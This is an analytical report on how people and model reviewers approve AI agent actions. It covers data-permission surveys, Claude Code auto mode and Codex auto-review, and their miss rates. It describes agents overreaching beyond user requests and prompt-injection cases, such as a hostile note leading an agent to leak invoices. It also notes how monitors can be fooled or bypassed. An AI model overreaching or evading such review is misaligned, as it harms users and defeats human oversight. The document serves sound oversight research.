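The most detailed evidence about users concerns the data that agents read and share, not the changes they make. For *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) recruited 205 people in the United States to train an imaginary assistant. Each person answered 20 questions about which data the assistant could use for a task, such as booking a flight. For each item, they could choose to always share it, share it this time, withhold it this time or never share it. In five questions, the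 researchers included data that the task didn't need.

Decisions varied with the subject, the tool and the data. People chose "always share" for 56% of entertainment requests but only 22% of financial ones. For travel requests, the rate was 44% for the calendar and 18% for cloud storage, where the assistant was looking for documents such as passport scans. Older participants were less willing to give permanent permission, and people who used AI more were more willing to share.

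People often failed to catch the assistant's mistakes. They shared unnecessary data 78% of the time when they wrongly believed the task required it, and refused 62.5% of the time when they recognised that it was unnecessary. Users can judge how private something is without knowing whether an agent needs it.

Wu and colleagues conclude that people's preferences resemble one another, because 69.7% of pairs of people had similar preferences for at least 60% of the data types. This agreement is weaker than it sounds, because for every tool in the study, people allowed at least 72% of requests for data the task needed. Two people who each allowed 80% of requests at random would match on 68% of them on average (0.8² + 0.2²).

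They disagreed most about some of the most dangerous data. Answers about account credentials, driving licence numbers and passports split almost evenly, while nearly everyone gave the same answer about their music history. In the wearables survey, nearly everyone said they would be very upset if an app shared their bank details. People can agree that a leaked account number would be terrible and still disagree about giving it to an agent that needs it to pay a bill. A survey of severity would therefore probably find more agreement than a study of permission decisions, but a designer couldn't work out from it what to allow.

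The researchers also built a model to predict each person's decisions. It combined a language model, which was given the person's past decisions and some background information, with a method that looks for people who decided similarly. The combined model was right 85.1% of the time, but the test was easier than real use. It covered only "always" and "never" answers, which left out more than half of all answers, and only the 181 people who had given enough of them. A program that always chose to share would have been right on 69% of the 7,563 decisions that remained. Without any past decisions from the person, the model scored 66.9%. With decisions from one to four earlier tasks, it scored 77.7%.

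The model would have shared about 15% of the items that people had said never to share. Accuracy rose to 94.4% on its most confident predictions, but these covered only about a quarter of requests. Such a model could save users some routine decisions, but it is poorly suited to deciding who gets sensitive information such as a passport number.

### Where practitioners draw the line

Past approvals can also be a misleading record of what someone wants. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, a third said they had become less careful over time, and 21% approved requests by default. The researchers warn that repeated approval may reflect tiredness or a deadline.

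Their survey also asked which requests people were more or less willing to grant:

| Request or condition | Response | Share of the 107 |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | More likely to grant | 98.1% |
| Agent works in a controlled environment | More likely to grant | 82.2% |
| Clearly limited scope | More likely to grant | 81.3% |
| Deleting files | Less likely to grant | 69.2% |
| Request doesn't fit the task | Less likely to grant | 67.3% |
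| Sensitive data | Would never grant | 61.7% |
| Email or other personal information | Would never grant | 58.9% |
| Administrator access | Would never grant | 56.1% |

Nearly everyone who answered was more comfortable with read-only access, yet most would never let an agent have sensitive data. These answers conflict when an agent reads a file of passwords, because the action is read-only but the data is sensitive. A single list of actions can't settle this, so a designer has to rate the data separately from the action.

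Practitioners also considered whether they could recover from a mistake and whether the action matched what they had asked for. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others as well. The agent stayed within its permissions, so a harm rating for the action "edit a file" wouldn't have caught the problem.

These people know more about software than most users, but they may overestimate how well they understand their agents. In the survey, 73% said they fully understood what their agents did, whereas almost half of the interviewees described partial or no understanding. The researchers recruited through their own contacts and social media, and just over half of the survey respondents worked in Sweden or Brazil, so the order of the answers is probably more reliable than the percentages.

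### Categories written by experts

Experts can supply distinctions that users might not think of. For *From Interaction to Impact*, Zhang, Schoop and colleagues (2024) held four workshops with 12 specialists in AI and interface design or safety. The resulting taxonomy has ten categories for the effects of actions in phone apps, including the effect on other people, which was missing from the first draft.

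The workshops also changed how the taxonomy dealt with reversibility. The draft had three levels, but the final version has five:

- The user can undo the action in one step.
- Undoing it takes several steps.
- Undoing it takes several steps within a time limit, as when an app allows two minutes to retract a message.
- It depends on the stage, since a customer can cancel an order before it ships but must return it afterwards.
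- The user needs outside help, such as customer service restoring a deleted account.

A separate category covers what remains after an action is reversed, such as the edit history of a shared document. Designers can also use the added levels to see when an action stops being easy to undo.

To try out the taxonomy, 15 people recorded actions in phone apps that they thought users wouldn't want an agent to perform alone. Trained annotators then labelled the 209 complete recordings. They rated an action's impact as minimal if an agent could do it automatically, moderate if they would want to confirm it, and significant if they would want to do it themselves, so the ratings were in effect approval classes. The annotators rated 27% of the actions as minimal, even though the people who recorded them thought users wouldn't want an agent to perform them alone.

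Pairs of annotators agreed on the impact level 95.0% of the time but on reversibility only 55.5% of the time. Reversibility had more possible answers, and people can disagree about how many steps it takes to undo an action. The 95% figure may overstate how reliably people can rate impact. Zhang and colleagues applied the same labels to more than 1,200 recordings from older collections, and if the figure includes those, agreement was easy to reach because over 90% of them had minimal impact. They also report that annotators who agreed about an action's other properties sometimes still disagreed about whether its impact was moderate or significant.

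*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) uses a smaller set of labels for tools that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol. Action type is what the tool can do, such as read, delete, send or spend. Data sensitivity marks health, financial, location, credential and personal-communication data. Externality is whether the action affects only the user's own environment or also other people, money or the physical world.

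Reading a bank record therefore gets one label as a read and another for financial data, which resolves the conflict in the practitioners' answers. But the labels don't indicate how severe the result would be, so "spend money" still covers both the £3 bus fare and the £3,000 flight. Yan leaves users to decide which consequences to allow, which to forbid and which to be asked about.

### How well a model applies the labels

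To test whether a model could do the labelling, Yan collected 538 tools from 36 servers and chose 120 for people to label, deliberately including ambiguous and high-stakes ones. Three annotators worked independently and agreed closely, with scores of 0.88 for action type and 0.89 for the other two labels, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

The model, Claude Sonnet 5, saw each tool's name, its description and the inputs it accepts. Yan used 20 of the tools to refine the instructions and the other 100 for the main test:

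| What the model had to match | Agreement with the human labels |
|---|---|
| The complete set of action types | 69.0% |
| The main action type | 90.0% |
| Data sensitivity | 77.8% |
| Externality | 86.9% |

A tool can have several action types, so the model could identify the main one and miss another. If it labels a tool "modify" but overlooks that the tool can also delete, a rule against deletion would have no effect on that tool. Across all 120 tools, the model identified the main action for 90.0% and the complete set of actions for 72.5%, compared with 78.3% and 43.3% for simple keyword matching. The model's main advantage was in finding the less obvious actions.

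Yan had it label ten clear tools and ten difficult ones ten times each. It gave the clear tools the same labels every time, but gave five of the difficult ones different action types on different runs. Storing the first answer makes the system consistent, but that answer may be wrong.

Yan then simulated a "never" rule for each action type. The model's errors let through 14% of the tools that the rules should have stopped and blocked 4% of those they should have allowed. Sending low-confidence cases to the user reduced the share that escaped review to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7%. Most of the misses remained because the model was confident about them. The test set was harder than an ordinary collection of tools, so these aren't typical error rates. Still, a user who chooses "never" for deletion doesn't expect exceptions, and Yan concludes that the labels aren't reliable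 enough to be a security boundary on their own.

Models have more information when they judge a particular action instead of a tool, but the question is harder. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten models on 156 short scenarios, each with a user's instruction, some context and a proposed tool call. The models had to choose whether to act, ask permission, request a missing fact or refuse. Three computer-science students labelled the same scenarios, and their agreement on whether the agent should act at all was only 0.543 on a scale like Yan's. It seems easier to agree on what a tool does than on whether an agent should use it.

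The models matched the students' majority answer 51% to 73% of the time. When Pochampally compared each student with the other two, the figure was 74% to 80%. Making an action irreversible reduced how often the models chose to act by 17 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model. But asking the same question in a different format also changed how often they acted, by up to 52.5 points for one model, so a designer could mistake an effect of the format for a judgement about harm.

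Three of the models were much more accurate when a written policy determined the right answer, scoring between 97% and 100%. This is a reason to have people write down what counts as severe and have a model apply it, instead of asking the model for its own opinion. It is also better not to have the agent rate its own actions, because all ten models stopped to ask less often when carrying out a task than when judging a proposed action. For one model, the share of cases in which it asked fell from 47.5% to 4.2%.

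In an older test by Zhang and colleagues, no model correctly identified the impact level of phone actions more than 60% of the time. The test used models such as GPT-4, so its results are weak evidence about current ones. One error still illustrates the danger of judging an action by its wording. A model rated clearing an empty calculator's history as significant, perhaps because the action sounded like deletion.

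### Why a tool's description is weak evidence

A phone's operating system controls the functions that its permissions name. A developer can present an app as a torch, but the app must still request access to contacts before it can read them. The developer may lie about why the app needs contacts, but can't obtain them by requesting a harmless permission instead.

The label for an agent's tool usually starts from the developer's description. Yan notes that no central authority checks whether the names and descriptions of Model Context Protocol tools fully describe what they do. A tool called "tidy contacts" might also send a copy of the list to its developer. A model that reads only the description would label the tool "modify" and miss the data transfer. Yan's human annotators would have missed it too, because they saw the same description and didn't run the tools or inspect their code. Their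 close agreement shows only that they interpreted the descriptions similarly.

An honest description can also mislead. A developer may forget to mention a side effect, or change the code without updating the description. A malicious developer could add instructions to the description telling the model which label to give. Yan tested only ordinary descriptions, so the 14% doesn't measure how the system would perform against deliberate attempts to fool it.

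A platform can make a label more trustworthy by enforcing it. For example, it can run a tool labelled "read only" in a container that can't write files or use the network. If the label is false, the tool fails instead of doing damage. This works for software on the user's machine, but not for a tool that passes requests to a company's server, because the platform can't see or restrict what happens there. For those tools, a designer has to rely on the company's reputation, outside review or limits on the data the agent sends.

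### What can be settled before the call

A designer can do much of the rating in advance, but not all of it:

| Part of the rating | In advance | When the agent makes the call |
|---|---|---|
| Type of action | For narrow tools, from tests or platform controls | For shells, browsers and other general tools |
| Severity of each kind of harm | From users' ratings, with experts adding consequences users miss | When the amount, contents or recipient changes the harm |
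| Reversibility | When the platform keeps a copy | When it depends on timing, stage or other people |
| Sensitivity of the data | For known sources, such as a password store | For files and messages with mixed contents |
| Fit with the user's request | Only for routine jobs with specific rules | For most other tasks |

The designer of a payment tool knows beforehand that it spends money and affects someone else, and can ask users how upset they would be if it paid the wrong person. Once the agent proposes a payment, software can check the amount and the recipient exactly. Deciding whether the payment fits the request requires interpretation, so the user or a model has to judge that.

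An exact rule can safely relax the permission check, for example by letting the agent pay a regular bill to an approved company up to a fixed amount. A model's judgement of the situation is better used to tighten the check, for example by asking the user to approve an unusual payment. If the model can also waive the check, one persuasive sentence in a web page or tool description might be enough to get a payment through.

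## Do people stop harmful agent actions when asked to approve them?

An approval prompt protects people only if they refuse harmful requests. In a large experiment with a coding agent, most testers approved a clearly dangerous command. People did better in a smaller experiment that described everyday actions in plain language, but they still approved about 40% of the actions that went beyond the task they had given the agent.

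### One dangerous command in a coding session

Anthropic published the larger experiment in August 2026, when it announced that a model reviewer would become the default in Claude Code. A model reviewer is a separate AI model that allows or blocks an agent's actions in place of the user. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Approving it did not run anything dangerous.

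The testers blocked the command in 143 cases (13.6%), while the model reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic adds that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and that testers blocked 6 that the reviewer had allowed. The other cells follow by subtraction:

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
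| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and the reviewer would have stopped 943 commands, six more than the reviewer stopped alone. Testers blocked 15% of the commands that the reviewer caught but only 5% of those it missed. People were a poor backup for the reviewer in this experiment, perhaps because the commands it missed also looked harmless to them.

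A reviewer that blocked everything would score 100%, so interpreting the 89% also requires the false-alarm rate, which Anthropic doesn't give for this experiment. In an earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic reported that the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from employees' sessions. If the current version behaves similarly, it isn't catching dangerous commands by blocking nearly everything.

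The earlier post also reports a harder test, using 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted. The reviewer missed 17% of them. Some of these actions were discovered afterwards, but employees had refused others themselves, so people do sometimes stop an agent in their own work. Anthropic conceded that the reviewer would arguably be worse for someone who already checks every action carefully.

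Anthropic was testing its own product, and it published the result to justify a change it was making. Its article doesn't list the dangerous commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious the danger was. The testers worked in an artificial environment and had no files or customers of their own to lose. Salerno and colleagues found that how closely people monitor an agent depends partly on how risky the task feels, so developers may be more careful with their own projects. But even if they were three times as likely to block a dangerous command, they would still approve it more than half the time.

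### What users do with prompts at work

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, but they are not necessarily careless. If one request in 200 were harmful, a perfectly careful user would approve 99.5%. Users also reject a far larger share of the agent's plans than of its permission prompts, so they don't accept everything they are shown.

The steps people take to avoid permission prompts are better evidence of fatigue. About half of active command-line users had written a rule allowing shell commands, usually a very broad one, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. Many users have therefore already removed much of the human review, so comparing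 a model reviewer with careful human review is unrealistic for them.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt gave users too little information, for example by showing the command to run a script but not what the script would do. The reports show that switching prompts off has contributed to harm, but they can't show how often prompts prevented it.

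Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. When users approved actions themselves, 6.3% of these sessions contained an action that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that scored at least 7 out of 10 for harm. With the model reviewer, 2.4% did.

This comparison uses real work, but users weren't randomly assigned to a mode. Anthropic recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to live systems, so people may have chosen manual approval for more dangerous work. A model also graded the harm. The sessions fit the experiment's result but are weaker evidence that the reviewer caused the difference.

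### Three ways to supervise a simulated day

Yan studied how 113 U.S. residents outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant on everyday tasks. The tasks covered a day of email, an airport trip and travel plans. The assistant proposed the same 18 actions to everyone. Eleven were necessary for the tasks, and seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had assigned. The overreach included buying a $25 lounge pass, permanently deleting an old timesheet and reading private messages.

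Participants used one of three designs. In the first, they approved or denied every action. In the second, a model let eight actions run and referred the other ten, including all seven overreach actions, to the participant. In the third, participants first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. Five harmless actions outside these categories ran automatically.

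| Design | People | Prompts per person | Time spent on permissions | Overreach blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 34 | 18.0 | 142 seconds | 59.6% |
| Model reviews first | 44 | 10.0 | 120 seconds | 53.9% |
| Standing rules | 35 | 10.9 | 129 seconds | 39.6% |

After statistical adjustment, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than asking people to approve each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1), and 14.5 points less than the model-review design (3.2 to 25.8). Necessary actions nearly always went ahead in all three designs, so people using the other two designs hadn't just refused everything.

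The gap between standing rules and model review is less certain, because it was no longer statistically significant after Yan applied a strict correction for multiple comparisons. The gap with approving every action remained significant.

Assignment was also only partly random. Yan first assigned people to the designs at random, then recruited more for the standing-rules design alone, so only 16 of that design's 35 participants were randomly assigned. But the gaps were larger among the randomly assigned participants, at 25.0 and 19.0 points, so the later recruits don't explain the result.

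### Why standing rules gave so little protection

Participants set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which left the decision for later. They set 16 to "never" and 10 to "allow". When an "ask" rule led to a prompt about an overreach action, they approved the action two thirds of the time. Of the 148 overreach actions that ran in this design, participants had approved 133, and the other 15 ran under an "allow" rule.

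Choosing "ask" is understandable, because a rule against all spending would have blocked both the lounge pass and the ride to the airport that the user had requested. The "never" rules that participants wrote blocked 31 overreach actions and 11 necessary ones. Yan suggests that rules limited to a recipient or an amount might have made it easier to commit to a firm answer instead of "ask".

Broad categories are only part of the explanation. Every attempt to access private information in the simulated day was overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked only overreach. Participants couldn't know that when they wrote the rule, and 23 of 35 chose "ask". Some also changed their minds when they saw a specific request. Participants got 56 prompts about kinds of action they had earlier said the assistant should never take, and they approved 24 of them.

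People with standing rules approved 66.8% of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 40.3% for people who were asked to approve every action. This comparison could be unfair, because a "never" rule removes requests that the person would probably have denied anyway. But if we assume that people with rules would have denied every overreach action their rules settled automatically, their approval rate falls to 54% (133 of 245), which is still well above 40.3%.

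Yan's experiment can't show why participants who wrote rules approved more. Writing the rules may have made them feel they had already dealt with the risk, and so see a prompt as a sign that the system was working as intended. Participants reported similarly high control in all three designs, so their sense of control didn't indicate how much overreach they blocked.

Approving overreach isn't always a mistake. When asked about every action, 88% of people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, and some may have wanted the help. Excluding that call, the approval rate for overreach requests was 32% when people were asked about every action and 61% under standing rules. For requests to read private messages, which are harder to explain as welcome help, the rates were 35% and 74%.

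In the model-review design, leaving the final decision to a person let overreach through. Yan's model referred all seven overreach actions to participants, who approved 46% of them. If the model had blocked everything it referred, it would have stopped all the overreach, but also three necessary actions, including the airport ride. Anthropic's reviewer does block actions, which is one reason the two experiments' results for model review differ so much.

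### Better information in the prompt

People blocked far more in Yan's experiment than in Anthropic's, even when they had to answer a prompt for every action. Seven of the 18 actions in Yan's experiment were overreach, whereas Anthropic's testers met one dangerous command in a whole session. Yan's participants also had nothing to do except supervise, and their prompts described actions in words such as "Read your recent bank transactions", whereas the reader of a shell command has to work out what it will do.

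Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much the content of an approval prompt matters. In one example, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. A hostile note in a document leads the agent to copy the full invoice records into a report, which it then asks permission to send to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so the user can see the problem only by knowing how the agent made the file.

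The researchers recruited 80 volunteers through social media and split them into four groups of 20. Each group saw a different kind of prompt, and everyone judged six safe requests and six unsafe ones.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
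| Those details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Stating the combined effect may have helped further. The adjusted rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 points lower than with the full log, but the interval ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. Hossain and colleagues hadn't registered their analysis in advance and call it exploratory. Half the requests were unsafe, so the volunteers had more reason to be suspicious than someone at work.

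The most informative prompt took twice as long to answer as the shortest one, and people found it more demanding. At 33 seconds each, 50 prompts would take almost 28 minutes and five would take less than three. Removing prompts for harmless actions could therefore give users time for prompts that explain the consequences, even if it didn't reduce habituation.

More information doesn't help if people skip it. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* analyzes about 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands under time pressure. Players missed only 12% of obviously destructive commands. But they approved one command, which ran a script named "analyze", 65% of the time, even though the agent's history, just above the prompt, showed that the script sent data to an outside address.

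Showing people a plan may protect them mostly by steering the agent away from problematic actions before it takes them. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 48 people supervised agents on live websites. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the strategies that used plans, but people weren't correspondingly better at stopping such actions once they became visible.

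### Do people pay more attention when prompts are rare?

Felt and colleagues wanted platforms to save prompts for severe risks, partly so that people would pay more attention to the prompts that remained. Anthropic's sessions give this reasoning some support: testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The model reviewer's blocking rate stayed flat.

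Habituation would produce this pattern, but so would tiredness or a wish to finish. People who reached 50 prompts may have been quicker to approve things from the start. Even early on, testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands. If showing fewer prompts only brought people back to that early rate, most dangerous commands would still get through.

The early rate may underestimate how well rare prompts could work, because testers who use coding agents at work may already have been in the habit of approving. Someone whose agent had asked only a few times in six months might read the next prompt more carefully, but testing this would take more than a single session.

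*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tracked approvals over a longer period, analysing 11,429 reviews of agent-written code by 400 people who had each assessed at least ten such contributions to public software projects. Approval rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, while the average number of comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the months studied, so reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general.

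Better code could explain part of the change, since the agents received updates during the period and Yu and colleagues didn't measure code quality directly. They found that approval rose more with a reviewer's experience than with the date, which is evidence against that explanation but doesn't rule it out. They tracked how many reviews people had done, not how often requests arrived, so their results don't show whether spacing requests out would help.

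Yan's results don't support the claim. People in the model-review design saw 10 prompts instead of 18, including the same seven overreach actions. They approved 46.1% of the overreach, compared with 40.3% among people who saw all 18. The difference is small enough to be chance, but it is the opposite of what the claim implies. Participants had also been told that the assistant would ask only when it was unsure, which should have made them more careful. But 18 prompts in about 11 minutes may be too few for people to habituate, and the decline that Anthropic reports occurred over a much longer series.

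Neither experiment changed the frequency of prompts while keeping everything else the same. The standing-rules design also had fewer prompts than approving every action and did worse, but its participants had written rules first and saw a different selection of requests.

Simulations can't settle the question. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer who is perfectly reliable at first and then tires:

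$$r(\ell) = \max\bigl(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02\,\max(0,\, \ell - C)\bigr)$$

Here *r* is the chance of catching a dangerous action, *ℓ* is the number of requests already reviewed and *C* is the number a person can handle before tiring. If *C* is 25, *r* falls to 50% after 50 requests and reaches its minimum of 20% after 65. In a test on 125 deliberately difficult actions, 57% of the dangerous ones got through when this reviewer was sent every action. When the reviewer was sent only 64% of the actions, 42% of the dangerous ones got through, even though some of them ran without review.

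The model shows how asking more often could make a system less safe, but Turan says this result follows from assuming that reviewers tire. The model also assumes that reviewers start out perfect, whereas Anthropic's testers caught only about one in six dangerous commands at their best. Turan proposes measuring fatigue in real people, which to Turan's knowledge would produce the first fatigue curve for agent actions.

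The closest independent experiment, *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026), varied when an agent checks with the user. The researchers were concerned that asking only at the end of a task lets one early error spoil everything after it, and that asking at every step is tedious. In the experiment, which had 48 participants, asking at chosen points along the way cut task completion time by 13.5%, and 81% of participants preferred it. It did not measure whether people stopped more harmful actions.

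The share of prompts that should be refused may matter more than the total number of prompts. In the browser game, about a third of commands were threats, and the average player caught two thirds of them. Players knew they were looking for threats, so comparing this result with Anthropic's 13.6% isn't a fair test of the idea. Still, removing harmless prompts raises the share that should be refused, and people may look harder when they expect to find something harmful.

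A proper test would randomly assign people to see different numbers of prompts, for example 5 or 60, while doing the same work, then show everyone an identical dangerous request at the same point. It would also need a second comparison that kept the number of prompts fixed and varied the share that were harmful. By a standard calculation, detecting a rise in blocking from 14% to 20% would take about 600 people per group, so the first comparison would need only slightly more participants than Anthropic's experiment had.

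## What do agent products use in place of a prompt for every action?

Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex now ask about only some of their actions. They sort the rest into approval classes, most of which resemble one of the 2012 mechanisms:

| What happens to the action | Example | Closest 2012 mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| It runs without a check | The agent reads a project file | Automatic grant |
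| A standing rule allows it | The user lets the agent run the project's tests | Install-time warning |
| The user gets a prompt | The user wants to confirm every code push | Confirmation dialog |
| The user reviews a draft or plan | The user edits a plan before the agent changes any code | Trusted UI |
| It runs in isolation | A script runs where it can't reach the network | Automatic grant |
| A model reviewer judges it | A second model checks a command that deletes files | None |
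| The product refuses it | The agent tries to send passwords to an outside server | None |

The methods agent products use correspond only loosely to those on smartphones. A standing rule resembles an install-time warning because the user agrees before the action happens. But users write their own rules and can withdraw them, whereas Android users had to accept a whole list of permissions. Isolation limits what an action can reach, so more actions are safe to grant automatically.

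Plan review resembles the review screen that Felt and colleagues proposed for calendar entries. In Claude Code's plan mode, described in Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the agent explores the project and writes a plan, but normally can't edit the code until the user approves the plan. The user can rewrite the plan in a text editor before approving it. When approving the plan, the user also chooses whether to check each edit personally or leave the checking to a model reviewer.

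Some classes of actions are defined by where the action happens, as a stand-in for whether the user can undo it. Claude Code has a mode that automatically accepts file edits and common commands for moving and deleting files inside the project folder. Location is a poor guide for untracked files, which the user may be unable to restore.

The 2012 procedure has nothing like the model reviewer, which judges each call when the agent makes it and can consider the call's arguments. Wijesekera and colleagues' Android model also decided each request separately, but it did so by predicting the user's answer. A model reviewer applies rules set mainly by the product's developer, so it may block something the user has always approved.

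Refusal is also new, because the five questions always lead to some way of granting permission.

### How Claude Code's auto mode works

In Claude Code's auto mode, a model reviewer replaces most permission prompts. Anthropic released it as a research preview on 24 March 2026 (Willison, 2026, *Auto mode for Claude Code*). In its announcement, which has the same title, Anthropic presented auto mode as a safer alternative to turning off all permission checks but still recommended using it in isolated environments.

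On 7 August, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August. On 22 October, it said most Claude apps on those plans would get the same default the following week. By late November, auto mode was the default for interactive terminal and code-editor sessions on every plan.

Claude Code starts in manual mode instead for organisations that use Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the American health privacy law, and for runs started by a script, with nobody there to answer a prompt. In scripted runs, it denies any call that needs approval unless a standing rule or another program approves it. Someone who wants the model reviewer to handle unattended work has to choose auto mode.

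Anthropic's configuration guide and the engineering post in which Anthropic described the preview explain what happens when the agent proposes a tool call:

1. Claude Code applies the user's and organisation's standing rules. A "deny" rule blocks the call, and an "ask" rule produces a prompt even in auto mode.
2. Low-risk calls run without review. These include reading and searching files, editing files inside the project, and running commands covered by a narrow "allow" rule. Auto mode ignores broad rules, such as one that allows any Python program.
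3. The model reviewer checks nearly everything else, including other shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.
4. If the reviewer blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and can try a safer approach or ask the user.
5. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

The reviewer targets actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. By default, that environment is the project folder and the repositories already connected to it, so a push to another of the company's repositories counts as external until someone adds that repository to the settings.

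The reviewer also has to decide whether the user asked for the action, and Anthropic has set a strict test for this. A specific request can override many of the reviewer's rules, but a general one can't. For example, "force-push this branch" authorises a force-push, which overwrites the history of a shared project, but "clean up the repo" doesn't.

The reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls to make this judgement. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve something. It also doesn't see the results of tool calls, so text from a hostile web page doesn't reach it. But it can't check where a detail came from. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job abc123, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up the right job or guessed. A separate check scans what the agent reads for hidden instructions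 and warns the agent about them.

In the preview, the review had two stages. A fast yes-or-no filter leaned towards blocking, and only the calls it flagged went to a slower stage that reasoned about them. The first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless calls, and the second reduced this to 0.4%. But the second stage also approved some dangerous calls that the first had caught, which raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17% on Anthropic's small set of real overreaching actions.

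Anthropic examined the misses and found that the reviewer had usually recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. In one example, the user had asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the reviewer took this as permission for a force-push.

### Actions the reviewer never approves

Some of the reviewer's rules block an action even if the user explicitly requests it. The built-in example is sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who still wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Organisations can add their own rules of this kind.

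Refusing leaks regardless of consent makes sense because nobody can undo them, and because the reviewer's most common mistake is to infer consent that the user never gave. Making users run the command themselves also removes any doubt about who started it. However, some users will switch from auto mode to the setting that skips nearly all permission checks, which is much less safe than approving one exception.

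The rule can stop a leak only if the reviewer model detects it. The preview version missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out. Anthropic announced the stricter rule later and hasn't published a separate figure for it.

A company can refuse an action more firmly by setting a "deny" rule for a particular tool or command. Claude Code applies these rules before the reviewer sees the call and in every mode, including the one that skips most checks. The rules give the same answer to the same call each time, but those that match the text of a command can miss the same command written differently. For example, Anthropic says that an "ask" rule for code pushes misses a push with an extra option near the start of the command. In auto mode, the reviewer still checks such a push.

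### OpenAI's Codex relies more on isolation

According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex works by default without network access in a sandbox, an isolated area that usually covers only the current project. Codex can act freely inside the sandbox but must ask to go beyond it. By default, the user answers these requests, but since April 2026 users have been able to choose Auto-review, in which a second agent answers the requests instead.

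*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 agent actions from use inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox, and the other 720 would have prompted the user in manual mode. The reviewer approved 713 of those 720 and denied 7. The agent found another way to continue after four of the denials, so it stopped to ask the user only three times.

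In this example, the sandbox made 93% of the actions safe enough to run without review by a model. The reviewer then approved 99% of the rest.

OpenAI's *Auto-review* recommends adjusting the sandbox when too many routine actions need review, instead of teaching the reviewer to approve them. For example, under OpenAI's own network rules, described in *Running Codex safely*, Codex can reach expected addresses freely, can't reach addresses the company has ruled out, and needs approval only for unfamiliar ones.

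The Codex reviewer receives more information than Anthropic's, including the agent's messages to the user and the results of tool calls. It can also look things up, as long as it changes nothing. This access should help it check details such as a job number, but it also exposes the reviewer to any hostile text in the tool results.

After a denial, Codex instructs the agent not to pursue the same result in another way. Three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews, end the agent's turn. The user can approve a denied action for one retry, but the reviewer checks it again. The reviewer can still refuse if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial, so Codex can also have a class of actions that are never approved.

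The reviewer checks only requests to cross a boundary, so it can't catch harm done without such a request. Codex uses labels attached to some outside tools to decide whether a call needs approval, so a tool with a misleading label might avoid review altogether. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that a model hiding its intentions could do harm inside the sandbox or make a dangerous request look harmless.

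### Does model review prevent harm?

The two companies have published these miss rates for their reviewers:

| Reviewer | Test | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, preview | 52 real cases of overreach | 17% |
| Claude Code, preview | 1,000 synthetic data leaks | 5.7% |
| Claude Code, later version | Synthetic attacks from Apollo Research | 7% |
| Codex | Synthetic cases of overreach | 9.7% |
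| Codex | Synthetic prompt injections of three kinds | 0.7% |

These rates can't show which reviewer is better, because the tests differ in difficulty. The 17% miss rate in the table is the only result from real overreach, and it is also the least precise. It comes from 52 cases, so it is consistent with a true miss rate anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

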